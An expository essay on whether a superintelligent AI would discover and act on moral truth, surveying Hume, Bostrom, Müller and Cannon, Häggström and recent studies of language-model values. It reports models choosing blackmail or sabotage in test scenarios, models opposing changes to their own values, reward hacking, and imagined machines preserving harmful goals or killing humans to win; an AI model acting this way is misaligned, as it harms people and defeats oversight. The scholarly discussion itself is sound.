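# Would a superintelligent AI discover moral truth and act on it? Moral realist objections to the orthogonality thesis

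## From Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" to the orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Defenders of the thesis hold that such a machine could outthink every human being and still go on making paperclips. Their critics, many of them moral realists, reply that a mind that capable would see that its goal is worthless and drop it.

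The dispute affects how careful the builders of advanced AI need to be. If the critics are right, a developer who gives a machine a bad goal can hope that the machine will correct the mistake once it is clever enough, whereas defenders hold that nobody can count on this. The dispute involves three separate questions: whether there are moral truths, whether a highly capable agent would know them, and whether knowing them would motivate it to act. People often treat these as one question, especially when they argue from David Hume, who made two claims that bear on different parts of the problem.

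### Hume's two claims

Both come from *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). The more famous one appears near the end of the section "Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason," where Hume complains that writers on morals reason for a while about what is the case, then switch without notice to what ought to be the case. He argues that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that these writers must explain how it can follow from premises that do not contain it. Suppose a river is rising and a family downstream cannot swim. Nothing follows from these facts alone about whether anyone ought to warn them. That conclusion requires a further premise, such as that people ought to prevent deaths when they easily can, which already contains an "ought."

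Interpreters disagree about how much Hume meant by this. On the dominant twentieth-century reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, he meant that no evaluative conclusion validly follows from purely factual premises. Some readers think he was denying that moral facts exist. Others think he was making a psychological point, that nobody first discovers virtue and vice without feeling approval and disapproval. The argument about AI needs only the first, logical claim, which leaves open whether there are moral truths.

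Hume also argues, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, that reason alone never moves anyone to act. On his view, reason compares ideas, as in mathematics, and traces causes and effects, but neither activity produces an impulse. A merchant adds up an account to find out what will pay a debt, and would have no use for the sum if he cared nothing about debts or trade. In the same way, knowing that one thing causes another does not move people who are indifferent to both. Hume concludes that reason cannot oppose a desire either, since only a contrary impulse could do that, and so reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He allows that a desire can loosely be called unreasonable if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or leads a person to choose means that will not work. Where neither mistake is present, he holds, it is not contrary to reason to prefer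 the end of the world to a scratched finger. The modern descendant of this position is the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that belief never moves an agent to act without some desire.

These claims are independent of each other. A philosopher could accept the gap between "is" and "ought" and still think that moral beliefs, however people come by them, motivate people without any help from desire. Hume does connect morality with motivation in what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* calls the "Influence Argument". He argues that moral distinctions can influence human actions but reason alone cannot, so moral distinctions are not the product of reason alone. A defender of orthogonality should hesitate to use this argument because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it apparently requires moral judgments to move people by themselves, with no further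 passion. Someone who wants to allow for a machine that judges moral questions correctly but does not care about the answers has good reason to reject that premise.

### The thesis and the terms of the dispute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its standard statement in *The Superintelligent Will*, which describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible artificial intellects can freely vary". If we drew a graph with levels of intelligence along one side and final goals along the other, nearly every point would correspond to a possible agent. Bostrom adds some caveats, and he thinks the thesis is true even if moral realism is true. Since the thesis is only about which agents are possible, it doesn't predict which ones people will build, and it is compatible with a strong correlation between intelligence and good behaviour among the systems that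 exist.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. A realist might say that torturing a child for amusement would be wrong even if everyone approved of it.

Motivational internalism is the view that whoever sincerely judges an act to be right is necessarily motivated, at least to some degree, to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of a woman who joins protests outside an abortion clinic until a friend convinces her that abortion is permissible. One would expect her to stop going. Internalists explain this by saying that her motive changed because her judgment did, since motivation is part of making a moral judgment. On this view, a stronger desire can still outweigh the motive, and depression or weakness of will can defeat it.

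Motivational externalists deny this. They would attribute the protester's change of conduct to a desire she happens to have, such as the desire to do what is right, which some people lack. The usual example is the amoralist, who understands morality well but is not moved by it, such as a person who agrees that giving to famine relief is a duty but feels no inclination to give. Internalists answer that such a person, unless irrational, either has not mastered the moral concepts or is not sincere.

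A moral realist can hold either of these views. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, realists need not think that moral facts will move everyone who grasps them. The claim that a superintelligence would act on moral truths therefore needs considerable argument beyond the claim that such truths exist.

### From the gap to the thesis

With these terms in place, the argument from Hume to orthogonality runs as follows.

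1. Intelligence, in the sense relevant here, is instrumental: it is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to whatever goals an agent has.
2. Exercising this skill consists in answering factual questions about how the world is and what would happen if the agent did one thing or another.
3. No set of answers to factual questions entails that the agent ought to have a different final goal. This is the is-ought gap.
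4. So an agent can answer factual questions arbitrarily well without being committed, on pain of inconsistency, to the conclusion that its goal is worthless.
5. Even an agent that did reach this conclusion would not change course unless it had some desire that the conclusion could engage. This is the Humean theory of motivation.
6. Greater intelligence therefore does not by itself change an agent's final goal, and almost any level of it can go with almost any goal.

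Only the third step is Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". The first is a decision about what to count as intelligence, and the fifth is a contested theory in moral psychology.

A more concrete version appears in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia article that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote with other editors around 2017. If aliens offered humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to earn it. They would have to ask how many paperclips, N(π), would result from a given policy π, and how to search for a policy that makes N(π) high. An agent that makes paperclips unpaid, because it wants paperclips, faces the same questions. The weak form of the article's thesis is that such an agent is possible. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything,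 and that it faces no difficulty in pursuing the goal beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. The strong form therefore rules out the idea that a paperclip maximizer must have a defect of self-reflection that stops it from noticing how pointless paperclips are and holds back its thinking elsewhere.

Yudkowsky then describes the machine as having no rival view of value; it only computes answers to factual questions about paperclips. He prefers this to the simpler description, on which the machine ranks outcomes by "makes more paperclips" and humans rank them by "is better". He thinks the simpler description leads critics to ask why so intelligent a machine fails to see that the human ranking is better justified. On his preferred description, when the machine takes a person apart for the atoms, it does so because it has correctly worked out that this leads to more paperclips, not because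 it disagrees with anyone about the worth of human life. It also chooses changes to its own code by the number of paperclips it expects from them. Someone watching the machine would learn which programs produce paperclips, but nothing about what is right or justified.

This makes the orthogonality thesis easier for a moral realist to accept. The machine's behavior, like a thermostat's, is not evidence against moral truths, so someone can accept orthogonality without becoming a relativist.

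This reasoning may prove too much. If a differently built mind can have different preferences, then presumably it can also believe that 2 + 2 = 5, yet nobody concludes that bad arithmetic is compatible with any level of intelligence. The Arbital article grants that this objection applies to some versions of the argument, including the simple claim that different causes inside a mind would produce different judgments. The reply is that false arithmetic damages an agent's predictions, while an unusual preference does not. Physics is as useful for working out which policies lead to paperclips as for working out which lead to happy people. This is a good reply, but it relies on a premise about what is useful for planning that goes beyond Hume's paragraph. It also concerns a machine that never considers a moral question, and the realist wants to know what would happen if it did.

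### What the gap leaves open

A realist can accept the is-ought gap, which limits what follows from non-moral premises, and still hold that people do not learn moral truths by inferring them from non-moral ones. Mathematicians, for comparison, know that there are infinitely many primes by proof from principles they grasp through reflection, not by observation. If "suffering is bad" can be known in a similar way, an agent could start from it, add the relevant facts and derive further "oughts" without crossing the gap. So the gap gives no reason to think that a superintelligence would miss the moral truths.

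Some of Hume's opponents held that morality could be as certain as geometry or algebra, and he answered them with an argument separate from the is-ought gap. He challenged them to name the relation that wrongness consists in. He argued that a sapling that grows up and kills the oak it came from stands in the same relation to its parent as a child who kills a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. He anticipated the reply that the child has a will and the tree does not, and answered that the will is only a different cause of the same relation. Few realists will find this satisfying, but a defender of orthogonality who wants to deny that a machine could know moral truths by reflection will need this argument or something like it.

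The comparison with mathematics has a weakness, however. A paperclip maximizer needs correct arithmetic because mistakes would leave it with fewer paperclips, but it might make just as many without knowing any moral truths, provided it could still predict how people who hold moral views will behave. A realist can say that a sufficiently powerful reasoner would discover these truths anyway, but that is a further claim about how moral knowledge works, and it doesn't follow from realism alone.

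Even if the machine does come to know moral truths, a defender of the orthogonality thesis can still argue that it might not be motivated to act on them. Another passage in the same section of the *Treatise* is more useful here than the paragraph on "is" and "ought". Hume wrote that it is "one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it". He demanded that the rationalists prove a necessary connection between moral relations and the will, one that would hold in every well-disposed mind, however much those minds differed otherwise. He thought that nobody could prove this a priori, because we learn what causes what only from experience.

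A realist cannot assume that moral knowledge would motivate a machine whose mind is very unlike a human one, but a defender of orthogonality also cannot deduce from the is-ought gap that it would not. The defender has less to prove, however, because they need to show only that an agent could know the moral truth and not be motivated by it, not that this would be true of most agents.

### What people expect of intelligent machines

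Most people's intuitions seem closer to the critics'. In June 2026, Myers and Everett's *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* restated the argument from the gap, that intelligence concerns "is" statements and an action is clever or stupid only relative to some goal. The paper then tested whether people infer an AI's morality from its intelligence, in nine pre-registered studies with a total of 3,895 participants.

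One of the main studies distinguished moral competence (understanding moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, explaining judgments) from moral motivation (concern to avoid harm, help others and be fair). In it, 362 people in the United Kingdom read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI, which had low intelligence until a scientific breakthrough raised it dramatically; Tom's story followed the same course. The researchers told participants to understand intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal Tom or the AI was pursuing. Participants gave ratings on a seven-point scale before and after the change. Ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points, with no significant difference between Tom and the AI. Ratings of moral motivation also rose, by 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for Tom. Participants concluded that the AI would care more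 about others, though they had learned only that it had become better at achieving its goals.

Myers and Everett asked another 365 people directly what greater intelligence would change about the AI. These participants expected it to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

The findings show what a sample of British adults believe about a fictional machine, and they are not evidence about what a real superintelligence would do. Myers and Everett likewise say that the orthogonality thesis "could still be true (or false)" even if the public rejected it outright. They add that more capable AI systems currently tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, which they attribute largely to deliberate safety training. People who expect a smarter system to behave better may therefore often be right about current products, but for a reason that has little to do with intelligence.

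## 2012: Bostrom's claim that the thesis holds even if moral realism is true

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if there are objective moral facts, and even if these facts motivate everyone who fully understands them. Much of his case depends on using "intelligence" to mean only instrumental skill. He avoids "rationality" because some philosophers think a fully rational agent must also respond to good reasons for having one goal rather than another. Bostrom prefers the narrower meaning because he wants to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system that isn't rational in this fuller sense could still have an enormous effect on the world.

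### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Bostrom illustrates the difference with an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday, though when Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because his argument requires only that such a man could be intelligent. The man might, for example, be excellent at forecasting and scheduling, and use these skills to move his dental appointments to Tuesdays.

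In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, the philosopher and legal scholar John Danaher (2012) calls this reply a "dubious definitional game". He suspects that a very skilled planner could not stay indifferent in this way. If so, instrumental skill already includes part of the richer rationality that Bostrom sets aside. His suspicion has some merit, because the man would pay on Monday to swap a mild operation on Wednesday for a painful one on Tuesday, then pay on Tuesday morning to swap them back. He keeps undoing his own plans, which looks like bad planning even by his own standards.

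The paperclip maximizer does not have this problem, because its goal is the same every day of the week. If Danaher is right about Tuesdays, the orthogonality thesis fails for some unstable goals, which the words "more or less any" already allow for, but it still holds for the goals that worry people.

### The objection from true beliefs

Danaher also sets out the objection that Bostrom most needs to answer. In outline:

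1. The more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs are, including its moral beliefs.
2. An agent with accurate moral beliefs is motivated to act on them.
3. So the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to act on accurate moral beliefs.
4. Accurate moral beliefs forbid some goals, allow others and require others.
5. So the more intelligent an agent is, the less likely it is to have certain final goals.

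Danaher thinks intelligence brings accurate beliefs almost by definition. He considers the claim that accurate moral beliefs motivate to be the weakest premise, since it conflicts with the Humean theory of motivation. The objection's conclusion is also only about what is likely. To refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about which agents are possible, the objection would need the stronger premise that accurate moral beliefs always override other motives.

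Bostrom thinks Hume's theory would answer the objection, but he does not want to depend on it. He offers three ways orthogonality could be true even if beliefs can motivate by themselves.

An agent's standing desires might be strong enough to override any motivation its moral beliefs give it. Danaher doubts this, because he thinks a moral belief provides a decisive reason for acting and so would motivate very strongly. But people often fail to do what they think they have decisive reason to do, such as getting out of bed. A more serious difficulty is that if moral beliefs always motivate to some degree, a machine that understands morality has another motive besides making paperclips, and it will do the right thing whenever doing so barely reduces the number of paperclips it makes. Such a machine could still cause a catastrophe, but making paperclips wouldn't quite be its only final goal.

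A highly intelligent agent might also lack the motivating beliefs. Danaher finds this odd, since reasoning well about how to achieve a goal requires accurate beliefs about the world. But moral truths, unlike arithmetic, may not help an agent plan how to make paperclips.

Finally, Bostrom suggests that someone might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs or desires, so a theory about how beliefs motivate would not apply to it. Danaher objects that this does little more than restate the thesis, because Bostrom simply supposes that builders could make such a system pursue any given goal. The criticism is fair, and the suggestion needs an argument that someone could build such a system.

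### A superintelligence with a blind spot

Bostrom then grants, for the sake of argument, that any fully rational agent would comprehend the moral facts and that comprehending them necessarily motivates. He argues that the orthogonality thesis could still be true if an agent could have "impeccable instrumental rationality" while lacking some faculty needed to comprehend those facts fully.

This is in tension with the idea that a superintelligence outdoes people in virtually all domains of interest. If there are moral truths and people can know them, ordinary people presumably know some, and a machine without the relevant faculty does worse than they do in a domain that interests them a great deal. Bostrom can reply that "virtually all" leaves room for an exception. A better reply is to concede that the machine isn't a superintelligence, because one that beats every human at engineering and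 persuasion is no safer for being bad at ethics. The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points out that an AI might overpower humanity by being superior in some strategically important domains, without being a superintelligence.

But it may be hard to remove only the moral faculty. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other, so an agent without the moral ability would reason worse in general. Railton draws partly on research into the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. He does not claim that every possible superintelligence must be moral.

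A critic can also argue that a harmful machine would need moral knowledge to carry out its plans. A machine trying to turn the planet into paperclips must expect people to resist, so it has to predict what they will do. People's behavior depends heavily on their morals, so the machine cannot predict it well without learning morality. If moral truths motivate whoever comprehends them, learning morality will change the machine's plans. Self-motivating moral truths would therefore rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph, the part that combines high intelligence with harmful goals. The exceptions would be machines whose pursuit of a harmful goal goes unnoticed until too late, and machines so powerful that human resistance makes no difference.

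The best reply is that to predict people, the machine has to know what they believe about morality, but not whether they are right. A historian can work out when a medieval monk would have fasted without sharing his faith. New cases are harder, because people reason their way to new moral conclusions and the machine may have to follow that reasoning to predict them. But it might do so without being moved by the reasoning, just as a chess player can work out an opponent's best move without wanting the opponent to win. The critic has to make the large assumption that following moral reasoning this closely amounts to comprehending moral truth in the way that motivates. The exception for very powerful machines also matters, since people fear those machines most.

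### Whether anyone could build one

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) deliberately leaves out metaethics. He argues that observation cannot currently settle disputes over moral realism, whereas his question, which motivations people could program into an AI, is mainly empirical. He defends the restricted thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

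Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximizes whatever reward signal it receives. The signal can represent any measurable goal, so orthogonality seems true of ideal agents. No computer could carry out AIXI's calculations, but Armstrong imagines asking a similar agent to design an AI that could exist in the real world and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who denies orthogonality must say that this designer would fail for some goal, G. They must also say that a human society with a million years, huge resources and strong incentives could not build an efficient machine with goal G, and that a rich society devoted to G could not achieve it. Armstrong thinks this last claim contradicts what we know of human nature.

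Bostrom's argument about the superintelligent AI that people might build starts from oracles, superintelligent systems that answer questions about the world accurately. Anyone who could build an oracle could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI would ask the oracle what each available action would lead to, then choose the one that best served G. Together the two would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. This also helps against the argument from predicting people, because the oracle, which understands human beings, does not set the goal.

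A realist could reply that an oracle that understood morality would refuse to help, so nobody could build a reliable one. Armstrong would find this hard to believe because every superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its actions, and it would be strange if it lost this general skill whenever someone changed its goal. He adds that designers with immoral goals would do everything they could to stop their machine from coming to care about morality, and the realist has to hold that they would always fail.

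Armstrong acknowledges that he has not proved the thesis for AI that people could build. A motivational internalist will also say that AIXI makes no moral judgments, so we can't use it to draw conclusions about an agent that does. That is true, but the orthogonality thesis does not require the agent to make moral judgments. A machine that plans superbly and never judges anything right or wrong would be enough, which gives some support to Bostrom's suggestion about minds without beliefs.

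### Possible agents and likely ones

These arguments do not show how likely a superintelligence with bad goals is. According to Arbital, the thesis requires only one possible agent for each combination of intelligence and goal, and many goals may be impossible for particular designs. Bostrom also says that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to produce. So a critic can accept the orthogonality thesis and still predict that real AI will turn out well.

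*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes roughly this argument about likelihood. It calls scenarios that assume an absolute separation of intelligence and values "highly unrealistic", because the two evolved together in living things and serve the same drive towards survival and growth. This gives reason to expect certain combinations of intelligence and values in evolved creatures, but it applies to machines only if their training resembles evolution in the relevant respects.

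Dung argues that current training methods give some reason to expect the opposite. In reinforcement learning, developers specify a reward function, which scores a system's behavior, and training adjusts the system so that it scores higher. Developers can choose almost any reward function, even the score in a video game, and train a system to maximize it very well. If the reward function fixes the system's goal, goals and skill are independent in practice. Dung also cites many cases in which developers specified the reward badly and the system still pursued it very competently, for example by moving in circles indefinitely to collect points. Skill at the task did not lead these systems to a more sensible goal. Dung argues that to undermine orthogonality, a critic must show that an agent needs certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities.

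He leaves open whether developers could train a system to handle the full range of complex real-world tasks using just any reward. If they could not, broad ability would put some limits on a system's goals. It is also unclear what final goal a system would have if its developers used other methods. The step from reward to goal is also weak, because a system may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied reward during training. This would make its goal harder to predict, but it is no reason to expect a moral one.

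### Evidence from language models

Developers first train language models to predict huge amounts of human text and only later use reinforcement learning, so the models might absorb values from the text as well as from the reward. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such values by having 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ with variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

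P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The further apart the two means are, the more reliably the model chooses the better outcome. This formula fitted the choices of more capable models better, and more capable models also had utilities that were more similar to one another.

The more capable systems agree more about what is valuable, which seems to fit a convergence argument, but some of their values do not look like moral truths. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models gave less weight to coercive power, which is encouraging, but they were also more opposed to future changes in their own values.

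Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models converge because they learn from overlapping text. A realist could answer that physicists who read the same textbooks also agree, and are right. But models that learn from overlapping text would tend to agree whether or not the text was true, so their agreement is weak evidence that they have discovered anything.

It is also doubtful that these utilities resemble final goals. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reasoned that a model with coherent values should choose an outcome at least as often after someone improves it, and tested this with series of seven increasingly attractive versions of the same outcome. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 passed in 58.6% of cases and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in 74.3%, so coherence did not increase with size. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found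 that placing the same choice in a different writing task, such as a news article or a Reddit post, shifted the exchange rates between outcomes by a median factor of 2.47. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, promised models a highly ranked outcome for good work. Judges preferred the result to work done for a low-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time.

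Models do show some preferences in their behavior. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models to start work on whichever task they chose, and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. The models broadly agreed in preferring explaining concepts to making ethical judgments, and professional and technical work to real estate, though few realists would treat the agreement about real estate as a discovery about value.

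Studies have found mixed results on whether the moral judgments of more capable models are closer to people's. According to *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), a tenfold increase in a model's size reduces its distance from human moral preferences by about 21%. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used 116 short moral scenarios and found that each developer's more capable models differed more from a sample of Americans, mainly because they gave less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. Kirgis calls the results preliminary. Realists do not think that majority opinion determines what is right, so neither trend counts against realism or shows that the models are approaching moral truth.

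The clearest evidence that training changes conduct comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%, but adding reasoning about ethics and values to the examples lowered it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations worked equally well, even though the assistant in them only advised users on their own ethical dilemmas.

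The researchers chose the values behind this improvement; the model did not discover for itself why some acts are wrong and then revise its goals. They started from a document describing the values they wanted, had a model rewrite the sample answers to fit it, and trained on the result. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehavior was 19%. Greater capability was no substitute for the training either, since Kutasov and colleagues report that the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to this kind of misconduct than Sonnet 4. In one sample, the written reasoning of a model that chose blackmail included the point that its plan could count as blackmail, and the model still went ahead.

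Other work at Anthropic suggests that the same methods can instill different values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behavior and then fine-tuned them on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. A defender of orthogonality would expect this result, but it concerns present-day models, and values might not remain independent of ability at much higher levels of intelligence.

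Good behavior in existing models cannot refute the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis is about which agents are possible. The models' training also explains the behavior. Better evidence for convergence would come from models that developers had trained on different texts and towards different values, if the models still moved towards the same values as they became more capable. Shared data would then no longer be the obvious explanation. A realist would still have to show that those values were correct.

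## 2021 and 2022: Müller and Cannon's objection and Häggström's reply

Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis by using "intelligence" to mean only skill at finding means to an end. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis in this sense but argue that it then does not help show that AI could wipe out humanity. Their paper appeared online in July 2021 and in the journal *Ratio* in March 2022. The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the argument for this risk needs only the narrow sense of "intelligence".

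### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk as follows.

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They call the first premise the singularity claim. They introduce it with a passage from I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could build one more capable than itself. Häggström traces the premise back at least to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to surpass human abilities and eventually take control. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis.

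Müller and Cannon think that "intelligence" means different things in different premises. In the singularity claim it means general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence implies a greater degree of this general intelligence. In the orthogonality thesis it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. Much AI research uses the word this way. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for example, drew on more than 70 definitions to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

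Müller and Cannon mark the difference with subscripts, g for general and i for instrumental:

1. Superintelligent_g AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence_i can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent_g,i AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read this way, but the conclusion no longer follows because the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. A defender might point out that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so a machine with the general kind has both. Müller and Cannon answer that the orthogonality thesis would then cover only the instrumental part of the machine's intelligence, and the rest might still affect its goals.

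The argument needs one meaning throughout, so they try each in turn.

### A machine with general intelligence

Müller and Cannon find the orthogonality thesis hard to believe if both premises are about general intelligence. People reflect on their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds, and change them, often when two goals conflict and they have to decide which matters more. Someone raised to count grains of sand could decide that this was pointless and take up something else. Müller and Cannon expect that an intellect far beyond the human one could do the same.

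A defender of the thesis might say that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, that they can but would not, that they would reflect but never revise their goals, or that they would revise their goals but not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon reply that all of these suggestions conflict with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

They deal with the is-ought gap in the same way. They observe that human ethics often starts from facts, such as that people avoid pain (Bentham) or expect others to follow universal rules (Kant), and moves to a higher goal or an ethical rule. It is enough for them that people make this move. They do not claim that it is valid, and they explicitly set aside the question of how rational it is.

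Hume could accept all of this. He never denied that people change their conduct after thinking about the facts, only that the facts can move them without some passion. Bentham's readers, for example, already disliked pain before they read him. A machine with no concern about pain might follow the same reasoning and have no motive to act on it. To show that a superintelligence would give up a harmful goal, Müller and Cannon need some reason to think that its reflection would have the same result as human reflection at its best. Müller raised this question himself when he answered readers on the online forum LessWrong under the name VCM, writing that one might say the paper assumes the results of reflection on goals are "not random". But results that are not random can still be terrible for human beings.

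### A machine with only instrumental intelligence

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis stands, but Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would threaten everyone. Programs such as AlphaZero already play chess and Go better than any human without endangering anybody. A chess program has no information about the world beyond its board, or even about what the pieces look like. To become dangerous, it would have to realize, as the AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagines, that it could play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and perhaps conclude that killing all humans is the safest way to win. Müller and Cannon describe this as moving to a wider "frame", a wider view of what is relevant to the task.

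Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with the general of an army. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders and stay alive, and his problem stays much the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battlefield changes, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon consider this ability to move between frames an important feature of general intelligence, and they ask why a machine that has it would never examine its own goals.

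Their main illustration is AlphaGo+++, an imaginary Go program with superhuman instrumental intelligence. They list thoughts that the standard argument supposedly allows it to have and others that it supposedly cannot have, including these:

| Thoughts it can have | Thoughts it cannot have |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose. | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery. |
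| I cannot win if someone turns me off. | Some things matter more than my winning at Go. |
| The more of the world I control, the better my chances. | Controlling the world could cause suffering and violate people's rights. |
| I should kill all humans, since that would help me win. | Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. |

Müller and Cannon argue that a system clever enough for the thoughts on the left should be capable of those on the right, and that the line between them looks arbitrary. They allow that there may be a continuum between the two kinds of intelligence, and that some technical design might fall in the middle, but they don't explore this possibility. It is important because a machine that considered every possible means but left its final goal alone would pose exactly the danger described in the standard argument.

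The examples of the general and the chess player also fit such a machine fairly well. The general gives up a battle because she still wants to win the war, and the adult presumably cared about the child before the game began. Each drops one goal to serve another they already have, rather than stepping back from all their goals and choosing afresh. On LessWrong, Müller acknowledged that he and Cannon have no theory of how goals relate to one another, and that an agent might need some immovable goal to judge anything at all. If that is right, a machine could keep widening its frame indefinitely and still judge everything by the number of Go games it wins.

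### Two attempted repairs

Müller and Cannon consider two further assumptions that might rescue the argument. One is relativism about goals, the view that any goal is as good as any other. On this view, an agent could choose between maximizing and minimizing paperclips only by appealing to a higher goal, which would be equally arbitrary. Even a general intelligence would then be unable to reflect on its goals, and people who think they reflect on theirs would be mistaken. Müller and Cannon consider this a serious drawback, because someone who warns of human extinction would have to add that it is a "risk" only in their own ethics, that it may be a good outcome in someone else's, and that the two cannot even discuss who is right. They also object that defenders of the standard argument have neither stated nor justified this assumption.

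Häggström calls this "a pretty bad straw man". He is highly skeptical of moral realism, yet he discusses the pros and cons of ethical positions almost daily. He is right that people can reject objective moral truths, want humanity to survive, and still give one another reasons. The standard argument also does not depend on relativism, because Bostrom's version of the orthogonality thesis allows for objective moral facts.

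The other repair is to suppose that the AI sees that it should not pursue its goals but lacks the motivation to do otherwise. Müller and Cannon reply that a defender would have to show that moral insight is possible without moral motivation, and that a superintelligence without motivation could exist and would be dangerous. They add that the argument would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis.

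Only the demand about moral insight seems fair. A machine without moral motivation can still have other motivations, as the paperclip maximizer does. This repair would not make the orthogonality thesis redundant either, since a machine that knows what is right and pursues something else is an instance of the thesis. Its real drawback is that it assumes moral insight brings no overriding motive, though many internalists would also accept this.

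### Häggström's four answers

Häggström numbers the four possibilities that Müller and Cannon raise about reflection, and answers each of them.

- **(I) The machine is unable to reflect on its goals.** He rejects this, because a superintelligence by definition has every relevant cognitive ability that people have.
- **(II) It is able to reflect but would not.** It would certainly think about its instrumental goals, since choosing good ones is a large part of intelligence. He is unsure how often it would think about its final goal. People do this more than other animals, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do it more still, but he describes this as extrapolating "wildly" and thinks the answer may depend on the machine's design.
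- **(III) It would reflect but never revise its final goal.** He thinks this is nearly true. Revisions would happen rarely or never, outside some special situations.
- **(IV) It would revise its goal but not act on the new one.** He rejects this, because in AI a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

His case for (III) rests on goal-content integrity, the reason an agent has to keep its present final goal because changing it would usually make that goal harder to achieve. Suppose that something prompts a paperclip maximizer to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard for comparing the two, and because it has not changed yet, its standard is still the number of paperclips, N. Say that it expects 10²⁰ paperclips if it keeps its goal. If it switches, it will leave the forests and the iron ore alone, and may make a few thousand paperclips to hold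 its reports together. The machine therefore compares

E(N | keep) = 10²⁰ with E(N | switch) = a few thousand,

and keeps its goal. It has understood the alternative perfectly well, and has rejected it for producing too few paperclips.

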